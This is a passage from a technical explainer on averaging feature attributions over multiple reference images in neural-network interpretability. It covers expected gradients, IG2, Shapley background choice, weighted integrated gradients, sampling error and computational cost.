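4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

A single draw can be far off. In the one-variable function from the beginning, the score rises until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, each draw gives either 2 or 0, but the correct value is 1. The average approaches 1 with more draws, and its typical error after 100 draws is 0.1.

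Sampling still uses gradients well, because 200 of them can cover 200 references instead of one. But the program never computes a full attribution for any single reference, so the user can't see how much the attributions differ between references. Measuring this difference requires running integrated gradients separately for each reference.

Erion and colleagues needed a fast method because they used attributions during training, for example to penalise a network whose maps were not smooth. Training with ordinary integrated gradients could take up to 30 times as long as normal training. With expected gradients, one draw per image at each training step was enough, because the errors averaged out over many steps. They used 100 draws for the maps they displayed. On a synthetic benchmark, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 scores, mostly by small margins.

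### Averaging IG2, and what the averages add up to

Zhuo and Ge average IG2 in the same spirit, and all their IG2 experiments use this version:

$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim D_r}\big[\phi_i(r)\big]$$

Here $\phi_i(r)$ is the IG2 attribution of pixel $i$ with reference $r$, and $D_r$ covers only images from counter-classes. The shortcut of sampling one random point per reference doesn't work for IG2, because GradPath has no formula for its intermediate points. The program can reach one only by computing every step before it.

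Both averages still satisfy completeness. Expected gradients attributions sum to the input's score minus the references' average score. If the Doberman logit is 8 for the input and 5, 2 and −1 for three references, the attributions sum to 8 − 2 = 6. Each reference produces its own GradCF image in IG2, so the averaged IG2 attributions sum to the input's score minus the average score of those images.

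For a linear model, averaging the attribution maps gives the same result as using the average of the reference images as a single baseline. In a deep network the two results differ, because the gradients along the path change with the reference. This is why the mean healthy scan and a set of 50 healthy scans could get different scores in the tests by Geiger and colleagues.

### What the average removes

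Suppose the Rottweiler in one of ten reference images wears a red collar. In the map for that reference, the Doberman's neck may get attribution only because it has no collar. Averaging the ten maps shrinks this effect to a tenth of its size.

Averaging does not remove differences between the input and features that all the references share. If every Rottweiler stands on grass and the Doberman is indoors, the attributions still reflect the contrast between grass and floor, however many references are used. Averaging also creates a blind spot for the references' average colour. In a linear model, a pixel's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the references' average value, so a pixel that matches this average gets zero attribution, just as a black pixel does with a black reference. In a deep network, such a pixel can still get some attribution, because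 the gradients vary between references and the differences no longer cancel exactly.

### Sampling error and spread

In the two-feature example, feature 2 has attributions of −4, 3 and −2 for references A, B and C. The mean attribution is 3.33 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2. These means add up to 2.33, which is the input's score of 1 minus the references' average score of −1.33.

With $s$ for the standard deviation of the attributions across $N$ randomly chosen references, the standard error of the mean is

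$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For feature 2, $s$ is 3.61, so the standard error is 3.61 / √3 = 2.08, twice the size of the mean. If we treat A, B and C as a random sample, we can't tell from them whether feature 2 counts for or against the input's class. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many references. Reducing it to 0.5 would take about 52 references with the same spread.

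As $N$ grows, we know the average attribution more precisely, so its standard error shrinks. The standard deviation does not shrink, because it measures how much the references disagree, and adding more would not make B agree with A and C. A report should give this spread along with the mean, because a user who sees only the −1 would not learn that one reference gave feature 2 an attribution of +3.

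Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that a mean can mislead badly. They use Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. For a single reference, the method replaces the reference's features with the input's one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each feature its average effect on the score. In the earlier example with $F = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$, it gives 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, whereas straight-line integrated gradients gave 3 and 0. Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values for a set of references are the mean of the values for the individual references, so the formula for the standard error applies to them too.

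Their model predicts hourly bicycle rentals, and they explain a prediction of 210. With 100 random references, the hour of the day got a mean attribution of −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15. That interval implies that the hour's attribution had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals across references. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1. The hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, but the mean makes it seem almost irrelevant because positive and negative attributions nearly cancelled. The hour raised the prediction when the reference was a quiet hour and lowered it when the reference was a busy one.

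Merrick and Taly suggest grouping references that produce similar attributions and averaging within each group. They tried this on a highly educated person for whom a model gave a surprisingly low chance of a high income. Education had a mean attribution of −0.01 over all references, but −0.47 in a group with 2 per cent of them and 0.08 in another with 28 per cent. Over half of the references were so similar to the person that they produced almost no attribution and pulled the overall average towards zero. The same procedure should work for image maps, though a program would probably have to sum the attributions over regions first, because maps of individual pixels are noisy.

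### Which references to average over

Expected gradients normally samples references uniformly from the training data, which includes the input's own class. This hardly matters with 1,000 classes of equal size, but with two, half of the references share the input's class. Merrick and Taly explained a rejected loan application using either all applications or only accepted ones as references. With all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applications, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total of about 0.23.

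Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes balancing the classes in the background data, the set of references that SHAP uses. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1 to patients who survive and 0.9 to those who die, and 5 per cent die. The average over a random background is 0.14, so the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.8 sum to 0.66. With equal numbers from each group, the average is 0.5 and the attributions sum to 0.3. Both are valid, but the first compares the patient with a typical patient and the second with an artificial population in which half die.

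A standard result about sampling supports Zhuo and Ge's advice to use many classes with one or two images from each. Suppose the attribution of a pixel has a variance of 4 between class averages and 1 between images of the same class. With ten references in total, the error depends heavily on how many classes they come from:

| Classes | Images per class | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
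| 10 | 1 | 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2 | 4/5 + 1/10 = 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 10 | 4/1 + 1/10 = 4.1 | 2.02 |

This applies only if the goal is an average over all classes. Someone who wants to know why the dog is not a Rottweiler should use Rottweilers for all ten references, because the difference between classes is not an error for that question.

In Counterfactual SHAP, Albini and colleagues instead average over each input's 100 nearest unlike neighbours. They argue that few users want the comparison that a fixed background provides. For example, a rejected applicant with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with accepted homeowners who have had accounts for decades.

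Nearest neighbours are not a random sample, so the standard error does not have its usual meaning for them. Increasing the number of neighbours $k$ reduces the influence of each one but adds examples that are less like the input, so the average attribution can keep changing as $k$ grows instead of settling around a fixed value.

Geiger and colleagues object to using random training images as references because they are anatomically unrelated to the patient's scan, so the path between them passes through implausible images. Averaging doesn't solve this, since every path has the same problem. Instead, they generate several healthy versions of the patient's own scan and average over those. These references share the patient's anatomy and differ only in details that the generator doesn't hold fixed. They should therefore have a small spread, but that doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a mistake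 that the generator makes every time will appear in every map.

### Giving some references more weight

A plain average counts a useless reference as much as a good one. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, replace it with a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{WG}_i(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x, r_k), \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{D_k}$$

To find $D_k$, the program computes the map for reference $r_k$ and masks the pixels with the highest attributions until the model's score falls to a set fraction of its original value. $D_k$ is the number of pixels this takes. A small $D_k$ means the map ranks important pixels highly, so the reference gets a large weight. The weights add up to one, so the attributions add up to the input's score minus the weighted average of the references' scores.

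If the maps for A, B and C needed masks of 400, 100 and 200 pixels, the weights would be 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. The mean attribution of feature 2 would change from −1 to 0.57, so weighting alone can reverse the sign of an attribution.

Tran and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 35 per cent over expected gradients on their main measures, using five networks and photographs from ImageNet and COCO. Part of this gain is built in, because the weights favour references whose maps identify pixels that quickly lower the network's score when removed, and the deletion score, one of their measures, tests for the same property. The weights, like deletion scores, also depend on the fill used for masking.

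They prove that weighting reduces the variance of the result, but only if each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the attribution from that reference. The method doesn't ensure this, because the weights come from the sizes of the masks. The search for $D_k$ also assumes that the score keeps falling as the program masks more pixels. This isn't always true, as the photograph of the reflex camera showed.

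Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, instead derives the weights from the question the attribution is meant to answer. To explain why a model gives this output rather than its average prediction, he concentrates the background on real examples whose predictions are close to that average. Suppose half of the examples score 0, a few score 0.5, and the rest score 1. A uniform background averages about 0.5, but nearly every comparison is with an example that scores 0 or 1. A background of examples that score about 0.5 has about the same average, and every comparison is with a near-average prediction, as the question requires.

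For a classifier with 1,000 classes, this weighting might change little. If $F$ is the probability of "Doberman", its average is about 0.001, and $F$ is close to that for almost every photograph of something else. To explain a contrast with one counter-class, the same principle would favour references that the model confidently assigns to that class.

### Replacing the reference image with a prediction

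Martino and Tschiatschek try to avoid choosing images altogether. In FRInGe, the reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, which they take to mean "no information". The method works in four steps:

1. Start from the model's prediction for the input.
2. Set waypoints between that prediction and equal probabilities.
3. Alter the input so that its prediction approaches each waypoint in turn, with limits on how much the prediction and the pixels may change at each step.
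4. Add up the gradients of the class's logit along the path that the image has taken.

FRInGe places its waypoints along the shortest arc between the two predictions on a sphere of radius one. The square roots of a prediction's probabilities give a point on this sphere because their squares add up to one. With two classes and a starting probability of 0.99, the halfway point is 0.82, whereas a straight line between the predictions would give 0.745. Martino and Tschiatschek prefer this geometry because statistical theory determines it up to scale, so the user doesn't have to choose a distance measure.

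The user still has to choose the target prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek use equal probabilities but point out that the target could favour another class or set two classes equal. Setting Doberman and Rottweiler equal, for example, would let the user examine that contrast without a photograph of a Rottweiler. Many different images also produce the same prediction, and the limits on the steps and the penalties on fine-grained changes help determine which one the program reaches. FRInGe's results therefore depend on these settings rather than on a chosen image. Its end point is also synthetic, so the user has no real example to compare with the input.

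### How many references are enough

Recommendations range from about five references to over a hundred. Zhuo and Ge say that IG2 usually needs about 10, and Tran and colleagues use 5 to 10. The official SHAP documentation suggests 100 random examples, according to *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022). In a pilot experiment for that study, both the attributions and the feature rankings fluctuated when the random background was small. Merrick and Taly note that the official KernelSHAP software warns users who supply more than 100 references, but 100 were too few in their bicycle example.

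The number of references needed depends on how much they disagree. The user should start with perhaps ten, compute the standard error of the average attribution, and add more references until that error is small compared with the attributions that matter. For images, the user should first add up the attributions over a region, such as the dog's head, for each reference, and then compute the standard error of the average of those sums. The errors of neighbouring pixels are often correlated, so the error for the region can't be calculated from the single-pixel errors alone.

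### Running costs

Each step of IG2 needs one gradient to build the path and another for the score. With ten references, this makes about 20 times as many gradients as ordinary integrated gradients with the same number of steps. Zhuo and Ge measured the average time per example, in seconds, on a GTX 1080 Ti, an old graphics card:

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Questions | Wafer maps |
|---|---|---|---|
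| Integrated gradients | 8.14 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Expected gradients | 8.34 | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| Guided IG | 37.0 | 4.48 | 6.39 |
| IG2 | 108.2 | 9.80 | 18.3 |
| DeepSHAP | 111.0 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 3,150.2 | 1.8 | 75.0 |

On photographs, IG2 took 13 times as long as integrated gradients. The ratio is below 20 partly because the program can process several references in one batch. For 1,000 photographs, IG2 would need about 30 hours and integrated gradients a little over two. A newer graphics card would shorten both times but probably leave the ratio about the same. Expected gradients took almost no extra time on photographs, because it computes the same number of gradients but spreads them over more references.

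Tran and colleagues say that their weights can also save time by filtering out poor references. But the program needs a map for each reference before it can calculate the weight. If that map comes from a full run of integrated gradients, the program has already done most of the work when it discards the reference. Calculating the weight adds little computation, since a binary search over 50,000 pixels takes about 16 runs of the model.

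### Different questions in one average

The main objection to averaging is that each reference sets up a different contrast, and the mean attribution may not be right for any of them. In the saxophone example, the brass tube had an attribution of 0 with a trombone as the reference and 2 with a teapot. Averaging the two equally gives 1, which is wrong for both contrasts. Merrick and Taly make a similar point about software that grades a student's work B+. The useful comparison is with work that received the next grade up, A−, and including all the other submissions would obscure that comparison.

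One option is to average the attributions within each counter-class and keep the results separate. The user then gets one map for trombones and another for teapots, each with its own standard error. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted "saxophone" at all can still recover the overall map by averaging these maps, weighted by each class's share of the references.

Separate averages need more references, however. With ten for each of five counter-classes, IG2 would take about nine minutes per photograph on Zhuo and Ge's graphics card. The extra time is worthwhile only if the classes produce different maps, which a small trial can test. If maps from different counter-classes differ no more than maps from the same class, a single average is enough.

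Even when each class is averaged separately, an average can still mix different comparisons. A, B and C all belonged to the same counter-class, but they didn't all give feature 2 the same sign. A class of dogs may include puppies, close-ups of faces and animals seen from behind, each of which gives a different comparison. Grouping the maps within a class, as Merrick and Taly did with their references, could separate such cases, but each group would have fewer references and a larger standard error.
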